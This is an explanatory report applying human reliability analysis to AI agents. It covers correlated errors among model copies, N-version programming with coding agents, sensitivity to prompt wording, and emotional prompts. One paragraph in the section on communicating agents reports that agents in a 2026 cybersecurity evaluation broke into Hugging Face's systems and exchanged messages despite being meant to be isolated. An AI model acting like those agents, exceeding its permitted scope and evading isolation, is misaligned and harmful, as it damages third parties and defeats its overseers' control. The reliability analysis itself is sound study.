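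Good handover practice therefore applies to agents better than rest does. The outgoing session needs to leave a note of what it has done, what remains and which facts it has checked. If the running total is wrong when the program clears the history, the note can pass the error on to the new session. Unlike a shift supervisor, an engineer can restart from the last point known to be correct, provided that the agent's actions in the outside world can be undone.

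People do better on shorter tasks partly because they get less tired. For an agent with a constant hazard, dividing the work does not by itself change the chance of success. If a task as long as the agent's 50% horizon is split into four equal parts, each part succeeds with probability 2^(−1/4) ≈ 0.84, and all four succeed with probability 0.84⁴ ≈ 0.50, the same as for the undivided task. If self-conditioning raises the error rate during a long session, running the parts in separate sessions will give a somewhat higher chance of success.

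Checking the work between the parts brings the larger gain. Suppose that a perfect check catches every failed part and the agent gets one more attempt at it, with the same independent chance of success. Each part then succeeds with probability 1 − 0.16² = 0.97, and the whole task with probability about 0.90. The second attempt doesn't help with a part that the agent gets wrong every time.

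## What changes when every operator is a copy of the same model?

A second person often catches a mistake that the first one missed, because the two have different training, habits and blind spots. When agents do the work, the second agent may have the same weights as the first, and so may every agent in every plant that buys from the same supplier. This changes a safety analysis because the error rate across all these agents depends on one model instead of many people, and because the copies may all fail on the same case.

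### Differences between people

THERP's tables list error probabilities that an analyst applies to whoever is on shift. *Summary of Project to Develop Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis* (Swain, 1978) calls these generic human error probabilities. THERP gives each one as a median with an error factor, to allow for differences between people, differences in working conditions and the analyst's own uncertainty. Dividing the median by the factor gives a lower bound and multiplying by it gives an upper bound, and about nine in ten values should lie between the two.

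Suppose people check maintenance records for faults, the median checker misses 4% of the faults, and the error factor is 3. If the whole spread comes from differences between people, nine in ten checkers miss between 1.3% and 12%. THERP assumes a lognormal distribution, which has a long tail of high error rates, so the mean miss rate is 5%, higher than the median.

A company with 100 human checkers will have some very good ones and some very poor ones, but their average miss rate will nearly always be between 4% and 6%. Using 100 copies of one model instead is like hiring one person at random to do everyone's work. If models differ as much as people do, the fleet's miss rate could be anywhere from 1.3% to 12%, and adding more copies doesn't narrow that range. Testing one copy does, because the result applies to all 100 if they have the same instructions and tools, whereas testing one employee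 reveals little about the other 99.

Even if the company knows the average exactly, copies can fail together. Suppose 100 plants face the same rare combination of alarms, and each has a 5% chance of responding wrongly. If the plants rely on different people who fail independently, about five plants will respond wrongly, and more than 15 almost never will. If they rely on copies that always respond alike, there is a 95% chance that no plant fails and a 5% chance that all 100 do. The expected number of failures is five in both cases, but losing all 100 plants at once might bring down a power grid that can cope with losing five.

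### Three checkers

When several people check the same work, an analyst using THERP chooses one of five levels of dependence between them. Each level has its own formula, and SPAR-H uses the same formulas. *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026) sets out the formulas shown in the table, where k is the probability that a checker misses a fault when the checks are independent. The last two columns give the results for three checkers who each miss 5% of faults.

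| Dependence | Chance of a miss after the previous checker's miss | With k = 0.05 | All three miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | k | 0.05 | 0.000125 |
| Low | (1 + 19k) / 20 | 0.098 | 0.0005 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6k) / 7 | 0.186 | 0.0017 |
| High | (1 + k) / 2 | 0.525 | 0.014 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 0.05 |

If the checkers are independent, one fault in 8,000 gets past all three. Under high dependence the probability is 0.05 × 0.525 × 0.525, or about one in 73. Under complete dependence it is one in 20, because the second and third checkers catch nothing the first one missed.

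All five formulas have the form a + (1 − a) × k, where a is 0, 1/20, 1/7, 1/2 or 1. One can think of a as the share of cases in which the second failure follows automatically from the first. Yang and Park point out that these values never had a documented basis. The THERP handbook recommended revising them once data became available, but analysts have used them unchanged for more than forty years.

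Yang and Park tried to estimate *a* from records of student operators raising the power of a simulated reactor. Their estimates for eight pairs of actions ranged from 0.20 to 1. These are very rough because each is based on 12 to 16 students, only one or two of whom failed both actions. Yang and Park also set *k* to 0.001, SPAR-H's default for a simple action, although the students failed some of the actions much more often. In one pair, the students failed the second action about a third of the time overall. Using that rate for *k* would lower the estimate from 0.53 to about 0.30.

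An analyst normally chooses the level of dependence between two tasks by asking how closely they are related in function, place and time. Distance in place and time is a poor guide when copies of the same model do both tasks, because two copies working a month apart in different countries have the same weights as two working side by side.

For equipment, engineers often use the beta-factor model instead. If β is the fraction of each unit's failures that have a shared cause, and three units each fail with probability p,

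probability that all three fail ≈ β × p + ((1 − β) × p)³

With p = 0.05 and β = 0.1, this gives 0.0051. For three checkers, a β of about 0.27 would give the same result as THERP's high dependence, a 0.014 chance that everyone misses the fault. Under high dependence, a fourth checker roughly halves that chance to 0.007. In the beta-factor model, the chance stays at almost 0.014 however many checkers are added, because the shared cause disables them all. If a language model misses certain faults on every run, the beta-factor model describes its copies better.

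### Why copies miss the same faults

Two checkers can fail together without influencing each other, simply because some faults are harder to find. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, applies a formula for this from earlier work on software by Eckhardt and Lee. If two checkers each have their own probability of missing each fault,

probability that both miss = (first checker's average × second checker's average) + covariance

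The covariance is positive if both checkers tend to miss the same faults. Two copies of the model with the same instructions have the same probability of missing any given fault, so the covariance equals the variance of the miss rate across faults. That variance is zero only if the model is equally likely to miss every fault.

Suppose that copies of a model always find 90% of faults but find the other 10% only half the time. Each copy misses 5% overall. All three miss a fault with probability 0.1 × 0.5³ = 0.0125, which is a hundred times the figure for independent checkers and close to THERP's figure for high dependence. This is true even though sampling makes each run on a given fault independent of the others. If the copies instead always missed the same 5%, dependence would be complete. The two agents compared earlier are the extremes, with independence for the one that fails at random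 and complete dependence for the one that always fails the same tasks.

The covariance can be smaller when the two checkers are different, and even negative if each does well on cases where the other does badly. Ghanem argues that buying the second model from another company may not be enough to make the checkers independent, because both companies may have trained on much the same text. Programs that check work by fixed rules or mathematical proof are more independent for the kinds of fault they cover.

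Ghanem also proposes a measure of whether a checker is independent of the maker: the rate at which the checker misses the maker's faults, divided by the rate at which it misses faults from elsewhere. If a model misses 20% of the faults in its own work but only 5% of the faults that engineers have planted, the ratio is four. Nobody has yet measured this ratio for a system in which one model builds, defends and tests the same software.

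### Ten forecasters worth 1.4

The most direct measurement of dependence between copies comes from a simulated prediction market, where traders bet on answers to a question and an answer's price rises as more of them back it. The price can be more accurate than any one trader, but only if the traders' errors tend to cancel out. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) had ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, trade on questions with one true and one false answer. The errors of any two copies had a correlation of 0.70.

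To see what ten such forecasters are worth, consider the average of their errors. If each of N errors has variance s² and every pair has correlation r, the average has variance s² × (1 + (N − 1)r) / N. The average of n independent errors has variance s² / n. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent forecasters that would do as well:

n = N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

Ten copies with a correlation of 0.70 are equivalent to 10 / 7.3, or about 1.4, independent forecasters. Adding copies hardly helps, because the equivalent number can never exceed 1 divided by the correlation, which is 1.43 here. Begin and colleagues confirmed this with markets of 5 to 40 copies. The measured equivalent number stayed between 1.41 and 1.48, and accuracy stayed between 66% and 70%, compared with 70% for a single copy.

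The correlation also corresponds to a level of dependence in HRA. If two checkers have the same error rate k and their errors have correlation r, the chance that the second fails when the first has failed is r + (1 − r) × k. This is THERP's formula with r in place of a, so a correlation of 0.70 falls between high dependence (0.5) and complete dependence (1). If that correlation held for the checkers who each miss 5% of faults, a second copy would miss about 72% of the faults the first missed.

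The result may not hold for copies working from maintenance records. The questions come from TruthfulQA, which is built around common misconceptions and may lead copies to the same wrong answer more often than maintenance records would. Llama 3.1 8B is also far weaker than current models. The copies could all see the market price, which may have made their answers more alike. However, when Begin and colleagues ran Llama repeatedly without a market, the correlation was still 0.59. Three other small models had correlations with themselves of 0.61 to 0.83, so the market explains at most part of the result.

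Begin and colleagues traced much of the correlation to preference optimization, a late stage of training that makes a model more likely to give the kind of answer that people or other models rated as better. In the open model Tulu 3, the correlation between copies rose from 0.56 before this stage to 0.80 after it in the 8-billion-parameter version, and from 0.47 to 0.75 in the 70-billion-parameter version. The larger model's accuracy also rose, from 68% to 78%. A developer may therefore improve each copy while making the copies less useful as independent checks.

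Copies of the same model still vary somewhat between runs, and an engineer can add more variety. Raising Llama's temperature from 0.3 to 1.0 lowered the correlation from 0.85 to 0.54 with little loss of accuracy. At 1.5 the correlation fell to 0.21, but accuracy dropped to 62% because much of the added variety was new mistakes. Giving the ten copies different roles, such as sceptic or domain expert, reduced the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44 without making them less accurate. Mixing Llama with Qwen2.5, a model from another developer, reduced it to 0.40, which made ten agents equivalent to about 2.2 independent forecasters. In this test, roles lowered the correlation nearly as much as a second model did, but the agents were still far from independent.

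### Models from different companies

A plant could avoid most of this problem by buying from two suppliers if their models made unrelated mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used answers to multiple-choice questions from two public rankings of models to measure how often two models picked the same wrong answer when both were wrong. In the first ranking, with 71 models, the average was 60%, compared with 33% if models chose among the three wrong options at random. In the second, with 349 models and usually ten options, it was 42%, compared with 13% at random.

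Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often on their errors. More accurate models also agreed more, even after accounting for those similarities. This matters when a company uses one model to check another. In the study, a strong model that marked weaker models' answers gave them too much credit, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have made the same mistake.

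Random choice is a low baseline because some wrong options are more tempting than others. Two independent reasoners would therefore pick the same wrong option more than a third of the time when both are wrong. Mistakes in the answer key also raise agreement, since two good models will both give the true answer and both be marked wrong. This could explain part of the higher agreement between accurate models.

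Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, accounted for tempting options by using other models to estimate how strongly each question attracts one wrong answer. They gave 38 models ten benchmarks and scored each pair's shared errors on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is the maximum. They also measured how differently two models write by testing how much more a compression program shrinks their texts together than separately. The fifth of pairs that wrote most alike scored 0.167 on average, and the fifth that differed most scored 0.086. Differences in writing helped to predict which models would share fewer errors, but even the most different pairs shared more than expected by chance. The experiment tested only models, and Tieman and Markou suggest also comparing whole agents, because their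 instructions, memory and tools may add variety too.

People's errors are correlated too, but models' errors can be much more so. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77, compared with a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 that Spiro cites for human forecasters. At a correlation of 0.2, ten people would be equivalent to 3.6 independent forecasters, while ten models at 0.77 would be equivalent to 1.3.

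The real difference is probably smaller. Spiro defines an error as the forecast probability minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would therefore have a correlation of 1, even if they had no particular mistake in common. The human range also comes from a separate study that used different questions. A fair comparison would give people and models the same task and score them the same way. Two experiments on computer programs come close to this.

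### The Knight–Leveson experiment, 1986 and 2026

In the 1970s, engineers proposed having several teams write the same program separately and having the computer take a majority vote of the results. This method, called N-version programming, works best if the programs fail on different inputs. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. After each program had passed 200 random tests, Knight and Leveson ran them all on the same million cases.

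*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with the original specification. The researchers combined 23 models with five coding systems and asked for each program in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 tests. The table compares the results. The expected figure for 1986 comes from a calculation in Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026).

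| | Students, 1986 | Agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs tested | 27 | 48 |
| Programs without a failure | 6 | 27 |
| Average failures per program in a million tests | 702 | 387 |
| Failures of the worst program | 9,656 | 10,469 |
| Tests on which two or more programs failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Number expected if failures were independent | 127 | 115 |

The students' programs failed together about ten times as often as independent programs would, and the agents' programs less than four times as often. The lower ratio doesn't show that agents are more independent, because one very bad program in each experiment accounts for most of the joint failures expected by chance. Overlaps with that program make up about 90 of the 127 expected in 1986 and 85 of the 115 expected in 2026. Without the worst agent program, about 30 joint failures would be expected, but at least 419 of the observed ones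 would remain.

The pattern of shared failures differs more clearly. Ron and colleagues found 121 pairs of programs that failed on exactly the same tests, often across different models and languages. One group of 16 programs with identical failures, plus one separate pair, would produce this number. In the 1986 experiment, the 21 programs that failed any tests each had a different number of failures, so no two failed on exactly the same tests. Even when two students made the same mistake about angles, it caused 231 failures in one program and only 37 in the other, because the surrounding code was different.

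Most of the agents' shared failures came from one mistake in geometry. The specification asks whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle passing through all three points, but for a long, flat triangle a much smaller circle can hold them. Knight and Leveson found that students across both universities also shared mistakes that came from a poor grasp of geometry or computer arithmetic. Agents may also agree because the specification has been public for decades and several models learned from the same published solutions. Ron and colleagues list overlapping training text as one possible influence on their result.

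Voting still reduced failures. Ron and colleagues formed every possible group of three programs, and the average number of failures fell from 387 per program to 131 per group. More than two thirds of the groups had no failures at all. But much of this gain came from outvoting the worst program, which was responsible for more than half of all failures. The other 47 programs averaged about 173 failures each, so voting improved much less on their average.

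A vote among three programs also can't correct a mistake that two of them share. If 16 of the 48 programs had identical failures, about a quarter of all groups of three would contain at least two of them. This fits the results, since the worst 5% of groups all had 419 failures, only slightly fewer than the 429 at the same point in the ranking of single programs. An engineer who picked a group at random would have a good chance of getting a perfect one, but also a substantial chance of getting one no better than its typical faulty member.

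The experiment covers only one specification, and it doesn't isolate the effect of using one model for every version. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) used 224 shorter programming problems and 12 models. Voting among three programs achieved on average 43% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed, but less than 30% when all three programs came from the same model. Voting among five programs raised the share of problems solved without any error from 0.88 to 0.91, while independence would have raised it to about 0.95. The choice of models mattered much more than the programming language or prompt style.

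These experiments tested programs that agents had written, not agents working in a plant. Failures among copies of a working agent could be somewhat less dependent on one another than failures among these programs, because an agent may solve the same problem differently on another run. They could also be more dependent, because working agents can influence one another.

### Agents that communicate

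Copies with the same weights can fail together even if they never communicate. If they do communicate, their failures can also be linked because one agent's output becomes part of another's context. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR later reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. The agents were supposed to be isolated but had exchanged messages, so an analyst could not treat each agent's behaviour as independent.

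In the NRC's newer model of dependence for human reliability analysis (HRA), analysts assess how a first human failure changes the context of the actions that follow. An engineer can apply this almost literally to agents by reading exactly what the first agent added to the second agent's context, removing it and running the second agent again. If the second agent then succeeds, the added material caused the failure. If the agent still fails, the shared weights or the difficulty of the case are more likely causes.

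Communication can also correct errors, because debate lets correct arguments spread, though wrong ones can spread the same way. Begin and colleagues had ten copies of Llama debate their answers instead of trading on them. When one copy was instructed to mislead the others, the group got 74% of the questions right, slightly more than a single copy working alone. With nine misleading copies, the group got 44%, which is worse than tossing a coin.

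An engineer who wants the second check to be as independent as possible should therefore hide the first checker's verdict until the second checker has finished. The same rule applies to people. Ghanem notes that a person who reads a machine's verdict before forming their own view is no longer an independent check on it.

### One repair for every copy

One large advantage of shared weights is that a repair to one copy can be applied to all of them. Knight and Leveson's programs contained 45 faults, and someone had to find and correct each one in its own program, even when several students had made the same mistake. Retraining people is even less certain. If 100 operators misunderstand a valve label and a course corrects 95 of them, the company may not know which five still misunderstand it. With copies, an engineer can change the shared instructions, test one copy on the valve and install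 the change everywhere, although a bad change spreads just as easily.

Whether this outweighs the danger of failing together depends on whether failures happen all at once or one at a time. Suppose the same rare combination of alarms reaches the 100 plants one by one, again with a 5% chance of a wrong response, and engineers notice any failure and repair the cause before the next plant is affected. There is a 5% chance that all the copies would respond wrongly, and even then only the first plant fails, so the expected number of failures is 0.05. With separate crews it is still about five, unless the other crews learn from the first failure in time.

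The copies lose this advantage if the alarms reach every plant at once or if nobody notices the first failure. The choice is then again between about five failures and a small chance of 100. A company that relies on copies therefore gains a great deal from introducing them at a few plants first and reporting failures quickly.

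## How far does the wording of an instruction change the error rate?

Editing the instructions shared by 100 copies of a model may change the copies' error rate even if the meaning stays the same. A human operator's success at starting a pump should hardly depend on whether the procedure reads "if pressure falls below 5 bar" or "when pressure drops under 5 bar". For language models, researchers have reported effects ranging from almost nothing to 76 percentage points. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what they changed and how they scored the answers.

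### Four kinds of change

| Kind of change | What becomes of "If pressure falls below 5 bar, start the backup pump" |
|---|---|
| Meaning | "If pressure falls below 4 bar, start the backup pump" |
| Ambiguity | "If pressure is low, start the pump" |
| Paraphrase | "Start the backup pump when pressure drops under 5 bar" |
| Format | The same sentence, with a semicolon instead of a line break before the next one |

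An operator who reads a different number should act differently. Ambiguity also causes human errors, which SPAR-H accounts for with a multiplier for poor procedures. People react even to some wording changes that don't change the facts. They choose differently when the same outcome is described as a loss rather than a gain, and survey respondents are more willing to say that a government should "not allow" something than that it should "forbid" it. A fair comparison between agents and people therefore has to keep the meaning constant, which is difficult.

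*When Stability Fails* (Riasat, 2026) shows how easily rewording a request can change its meaning. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 each received a table of gene statistics and a request for the top 20 genes, in two wordings. Each model gave nearly identical answers over ten runs of the same prompt. But when the wording changed, the two lists shared about 17 genes for GPT-5.2 (an overlap score of 0.74), three for Gemini 3 (0.08) and all 20 for Claude (1.00). Repeating one prompt would not have revealed how much Gemini's list depended on the wording.

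However, as Riasat acknowledges, one wording emphasised statistical significance and the other the size of the effect, so a human statistician might also have changed the list. In a related ranking test, Claude returned 20 gene names per run that were not in the table, so its perfect overlap doesn't prove careful reading.

### One character in a prompt

The early experiments changed only the format. In the best-known result, cited in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), Sclar and colleagues found that formatting could change a model's performance by up to 76 points on some tasks. Prompts for multiple-choice tests often begin with a few solved examples, and Su and colleagues tried 30 different characters as the separator between them. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the gap between the best and worst separator was 18 to 29 points for three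 small open models. A version of Llama nearly nine times larger was no less sensitive to the choice of separator.

GPT-4o's accuracy ranged from 79% with "@" as the separator to 33% with "?". It averaged 69% across all 30 separators, with a standard deviation of 8.8 points. The "?" score is about four standard deviations below that average and alone accounts for more than half of the variance. The other 29 separators averaged about 71%, and most of them did little harm.

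In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that much of the reported sensitivity to wording comes from the scoring. In many tests, a program either compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the listed options, without checking the answer it would write, or searches the output for an answer in one exact form. A new prompt format can lead the model to express a correct answer in a form that the program doesn't recognise.

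To test this, Hua and colleagues ran seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates. On one set of science questions, the accuracy of Gemma-2, a small open model, varied between 25% and 90% under the rigid scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When another language model judged whether each written answer matched the correct one, the standard deviation fell to half a point. On mathematics problems, a rule-based program that recognised equivalent expressions gave similarly steady results.

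This is a strong objection to the largest format effects, possibly including some that Su and colleagues found. But the average can stay steady while results on individual questions change. Hua and colleagues had people check the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. Their verdict, right or wrong, was the same under every template for 73% of the questions, but for only 52% of those from GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions.

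A single change of template has a limited effect. The agreement between templates, a kappa of 0.81, implies that two templates would on average disagree on at most about 9% of the questions. Gains on some questions offset losses on others, so the overall score barely changes. A stable overall score is good enough for ranking models, but a plant that needs one particular task done every day also has to know whether that task is among the 9%. Small rounding differences between runs may explain some of the changed answers.

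Newer models are less sensitive to wording but still affected by it. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (Janeiro, Videau and colleagues, 2026) cites Brittlebench, a 2026 benchmark on which changes that preserved meaning reduced the performance of leading models by up to 12%.

### Paraphrased tasks for agents

In their study of agent reliability, Rabanser and colleagues had GPT-4o write five variants of each task's instructions and measured

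prompt robustness = accuracy with the variants / accuracy with the original, capped at 1

When the wording of instructions changed, most of the leading models lost very little accuracy on τ-bench, a simulated customer service test, but several lost a lot on GAIA, which consists of open-ended assistant tasks. The most recent models were modestly better. The researchers suggest that accuracy falls less on τ-bench because few sequences of tool calls are valid, whereas on GAIA a slightly different reading of the request can lead to a different web search, and later steps build on the results.

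Most of the same agents performed only slightly worse under other disturbances, when a fifth of their tool calls ran into simulated faults or when the researchers renamed data fields and changed date formats. Format seems to matter less here than in the multiple-choice tests, at least for the information that tools return.

The variants were not pure paraphrases. The researchers wanted to imitate real users, so they included typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. Some variants also changed the difficulty. In one original task, the agent must find the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. The wording of one variant includes both France and Paris, so the agent only has to find the population.

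The ratio can also miss a serious problem. If an agent succeeds 45% of the time with the original wording and 95% of the time with every variant, the cap gives it a perfect robustness score of 1, even though rewording the instruction more than doubles its accuracy. If the original and four variants give 95% and the fifth variant gives 45%, the ratio is 0.85 / 0.95 = 0.89, which looks like a mild weakness across all variants even though one variant causes the whole drop.

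### The same paraphrases for people and models

Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, gave people and models the same reworded instructions for judging text. For example, one wording asked whether a reply in a conversation was understandable, and another asked whether it was "clear and easy to comprehend". Five models used five wordings of each instruction, and ten people rated 650 items using the same wordings.

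Agreement, measured with Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two raters), was 0.80 for the people. The models averaged 0.40 in the paper's detailed results, though the paper gives 0.24 elsewhere. Repeating one wording five times gave the models a kappa of 0.89, so random variation can't explain most of their disagreement. They were most consistent when checking an answer against evidence (0.69) and among the least consistent when rating the overall quality of a dialogue (0.26).

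The human figure is uncertain. It combines the effect of wording with ordinary disagreement between people, which should lower it, but the annotators may have remembered items they had already rated, which would raise it. Another measure of agreement gave only 0.63 for the same ratings. Subasic and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which paraphrasing the guidelines reduced agreement between human annotators from 0.81 to 0.72. Paraphrase therefore affects people too, but their agreement fell by about 0.1, compared with about 0.5 for the models. It might affect trained operators following a familiar procedure even less.

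The models' temperature was almost zero in this experiment. When Subasic and colleagues raised it to 0.7 and repeated a single wording, kappa fell to 0.39, so sampling caused about as much disagreement as rewording had. An engineer can average out the variation from sampling by running the same prompt several times, but this doesn't remove the effect of the wording, which is present in every run.

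As in Hua and colleagues' results, the averages changed much less than the individual verdicts. On the three datasets with public human scores, the verdicts' correlation with those scores was only 0.00 to 0.02 higher with the best wording than with the default. The experiment provides little evidence about the newest models, because it measured only how well GPT-5.1 agreed with GPT-4o, not how GPT-5.1 responded to rewording.

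### Why equivalent wordings give different results

Two sentences with the same meaning reach a language model as different sequences of tokens. Training on varied text teaches the model to treat many such sentences alike, but not perfectly, partly because some wordings are more familiar than others. Janeiro and colleagues trained models from scratch on the same documents in different wordings or languages, so the underlying facts were the same. The models' scores still differed by more than two points under standard multiple-choice scoring. Scoring each answer option by whichever of several phrasings was most probable under the model reduced the gaps to less than one point.

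Models do worse when the right answer is improbable text. This experiment varied the answers, not the instructions, but an unfamiliar instruction could plausibly raise the error rate too. An operator who reads an odd sentence can rely on training and knowledge of the plant, or ask a colleague what it means. An agent also has its training, but it may act on its first reading.

Format can also affect which parts of the prompt a model uses. Su and colleagues gave models a dictionary look-up task and found that good separators increased attention to the tokens needed for the answer. Naming the separator in the prompt made the models more robust and raised one Qwen model's MMLU score by 14 points.

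Some of these weaknesses are predictable enough to fix. In *PentestEval*, Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) tested models on the stages of a simulated security attack. One stage required them to decide which known vulnerabilities applied to a target. Several models wrongly placed version 5.0.20 of a program outside the range "5.0.0 ≤ ThinkPHP5 ≤ 5.0.23", but answered correctly when the text said "versions 5.0.0 through 5.0.23". Misread version numbers accounted for about half of the errors at this stage. Engineers can write ranges in words for models, just as procedure writers avoid double negatives for human operators.

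Other effects are much harder to predict. Subasic and colleagues found that prompts with more similar meanings did not produce more similar judgements, and that no wording was best on every dataset. Using a model to choose the wording may not help. *Benchmarking Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models can write alternative prompts but can't predict which will work best.

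### Ten wordings, one deployment

Suppose an agent succeeds 95% of the time under nine wordings of an instruction and 45% of the time under a tenth. Its average success rate is

(9 × 0.95 + 0.45) / 10 = 0.90

so an analyst might enter an error probability of 10% in the fault tree. But a company that builds one wording into its system will never see that rate. In 1,000 tasks it will have about 50 failures or about 550, depending on which wording it chose. If 100 plants install the same instructions, all of them will have the same rate.

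More runs do not help if none of them use the deployed wording. A thousand runs with a good wording would give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4% to 6% for that wording's error rate, but the interval would not apply to the bad one. Testing several wordings is better, though an engineer who picks five of the ten at random will still miss the bad one half of the time.

The easiest solution is to test the exact text the agent will use. Twenty runs would produce about one failure with a good wording and about 11 with the bad one, a large enough difference to tell the two apart. The engineer would have to repeat the test after every edit, including edits that only tidy the language.

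Another option is to run the agent with three different wordings and take the majority result. If failures are otherwise independent, three good wordings give the right result 99.3% of the time. If one of the three is the bad wording, they still do so 94.5% of the time, because the two good ones usually agree on the right result. Subasic and colleagues found some support for this approach when they averaged a judge's scores over five wordings, which raised the correlation with human scores from between 0.42 and 0.49 for the default wording to about 0.54. They did not compare this with running one wording five times, so some of the gain may come from repetition alone.

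The 10% average is the agent's overall failure rate if customers type their own requests and use each of the ten wordings equally often. But it is hard to know how common each wording is. Rabanser and colleagues point out that classical reliability engineering assumes a known distribution of demands, and that agents have no such fixed distribution.

### A procedures factor or a random term?

HRA's procedures factor suits instructions that are ambiguous or missing information, because both flaws should harm agents as well as operators. In PentestEval, for example, telling the models the correct goal of each attack step raised their average score for choosing the next move from 0.25 to 0.50. The factor could also cover known weaknesses such as symbolic ranges, although the multipliers would need new values.

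SPAR-H's method of rating procedures doesn't suit paraphrases, because the analyst can't rate an effect that isn't visible in the text. In the example above, the odds of failure are 0.05 / 0.95 = 0.053 under the good wording and 0.55 / 0.45 = 1.22 under the bad one, about 23 times higher. SPAR-H's multiplier for poor procedures is only 5, and an analyst reading ten clear sentences would have no reason to rate any of them as poor.

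The alternative is to treat wording as a random influence, much as THERP allows for differences between operators. SPAR-H's correction formula multiplies the odds of failure, and taking logarithms turns multiplication into addition, so the analyst could write

log odds of failure = effect of task and known conditions + w

where w is a random number that takes one value for each wording. Every run with the same wording shares the same w, in the way that every shift worked by one operator shares that operator's skill.

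*AfriSyCo* (Awuni, Gyening and Owusu, 2026) shows how much the choice of wording can change a conclusion. The researchers asked seven small open models factual questions in six African languages and followed each correct answer with a message naming a wrong option. The models chose the wrong option 30.4 percentage points more often when the message called it correct than when it called it possible. The effect was 42.5, 28.5 or 20.1 points, depending on which of three sets of wordings was used. A confidence interval that allowed only for the choice of questions ran from 28.4 to 32.3 points. One that also allowed for the choice of wordings ran from 20.7 to 42.0, more than five times as wide, though three sets are too few to estimate the variation well. In a separate test of one model in Twi, a single paraphrase cut the rate of choosing the wrong answer from 70.8% to 4.2%.

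The shape of the random term matters as much as its size. Statisticians usually assume that such a term follows a bell curve. Under a bell curve with the same mean and standard deviation as the ten wordings on the log-odds scale, about one wording in 740 would be as bad as the tenth, whereas in the example one in ten is. GPT-4o's results with different separators also included one value far from the rest. An analyst should therefore record the worst wording found as well as the average.

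An engineer can choose the wording of a fixed instruction, unlike an operator's skill. Once the engineer has tested the exact text, the measured error rate includes its effect, and the analyst no longer needs a random term for that instruction. The term is still needed for text that the engineer doesn't control, such as customers' requests, web pages and messages from other agents. Suppliers may offer little help in estimating it. *POSIX* (Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues, 2024) notes that the documents published with widely used models often contain no analysis of prompt sensitivity. An analyst could instead collect real requests, run the agent several times on each, and measure how much the failure rate varies between requests that ask for the same thing.

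## Do threats, praise and stress in a prompt act like stress on a person?

An operator whose manager says "get this wrong and the plant shuts down" may do the task worse, which is why HRA counts stress as a performance shaping factor. Users have also tried threats, praise and pleas on language models, usually hoping for better answers.

### Stress in the HRA tables

In SPAR-H, the multiplier for stress rises from 2 to 5 if the stress is extreme. Time pressure has its own factor. If the operator has barely enough time for a diagnosis, the multiplier is 10, and if the time is too short, SPAR-H treats failure as certain. In THERP, the effect of stress also depends on the task. For experienced operators, the handbook gives these values:

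| Stress | Following a procedure step by step | Responding to a changing situation |
|---|---|---|
| Very low | × 2 | × 2 |
| Optimum | × 1 | × 1 |
| Moderately high | × 2 | × 5 |
| Extremely high | × 5 | error probability of 0.25 |

Too little stress doubles a person's probability of error, and so does a moderate excess of stress during a step-by-step task. This agrees with the Yerkes–Dodson law, according to which performance improves with arousal up to a point and then declines.

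The inverted U comes from a 1908 experiment by Robert Yerkes and John Dodson, who gave mice an electric shock whenever they entered the darker of two boxes and counted how many trials the mice needed to learn to avoid it. Stronger shocks made the mice learn faster when the boxes were easy to tell apart, but a medium shock worked best when they were hard to tell apart. There were only a few mice in each group, and the experiment measured learning under punishment, not how well a trained person works under stress. The inverted U is also hard to refute, because if stress improves performance, one can say that the operators started below the optimum, and if it harms performance, that they started above it.

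The evidence that severe stress causes errors is better. Under threat, the body releases adrenaline within seconds and cortisol over the following minutes. The heart beats faster, the hands may shake, attention narrows to the threat, and the person can keep fewer things in mind at once. An operator may therefore stare at one flashing alarm and miss the gauge next to it. Cortisol stays high for some time after the danger has passed, so the operator may make more errors on the next task too.

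A language model has no hormones, so if a threat changes its error rate, it must do so in some other way. The threat can reach the model only as text in its context, and any effect ends when a program removes that text.

### Emotional wording and accuracy

Early experiments suggested that emotional prompts help. In EmotionPrompt (2023), Li and colleagues added sentences such as "This is very important to my career" to instructions and reported relative gains of 8% on one set of tasks and 115% on another. The second set scored guessing as zero, so a rise from 2 points to 4.3 would be a 115% gain. NegativePrompt (2024) used discouraging sentences and also reported gains. StressPrompt (2024) used prompts that people had rated for stressfulness and found that models did best with moderate stress, as the Yerkes–Dodson law predicts. If encouraging and discouraging sentences both help, adding a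 sentence may matter more than its emotional content.

Later tests found much smaller effects. In *Prompting Science Report 3* (2025), Meincke, Mollick and colleagues at the Wharton business school tested whether threatening models or offering to tip them changed their performance on difficult multiple-choice questions. Neither generally made a significant difference to overall accuracy.
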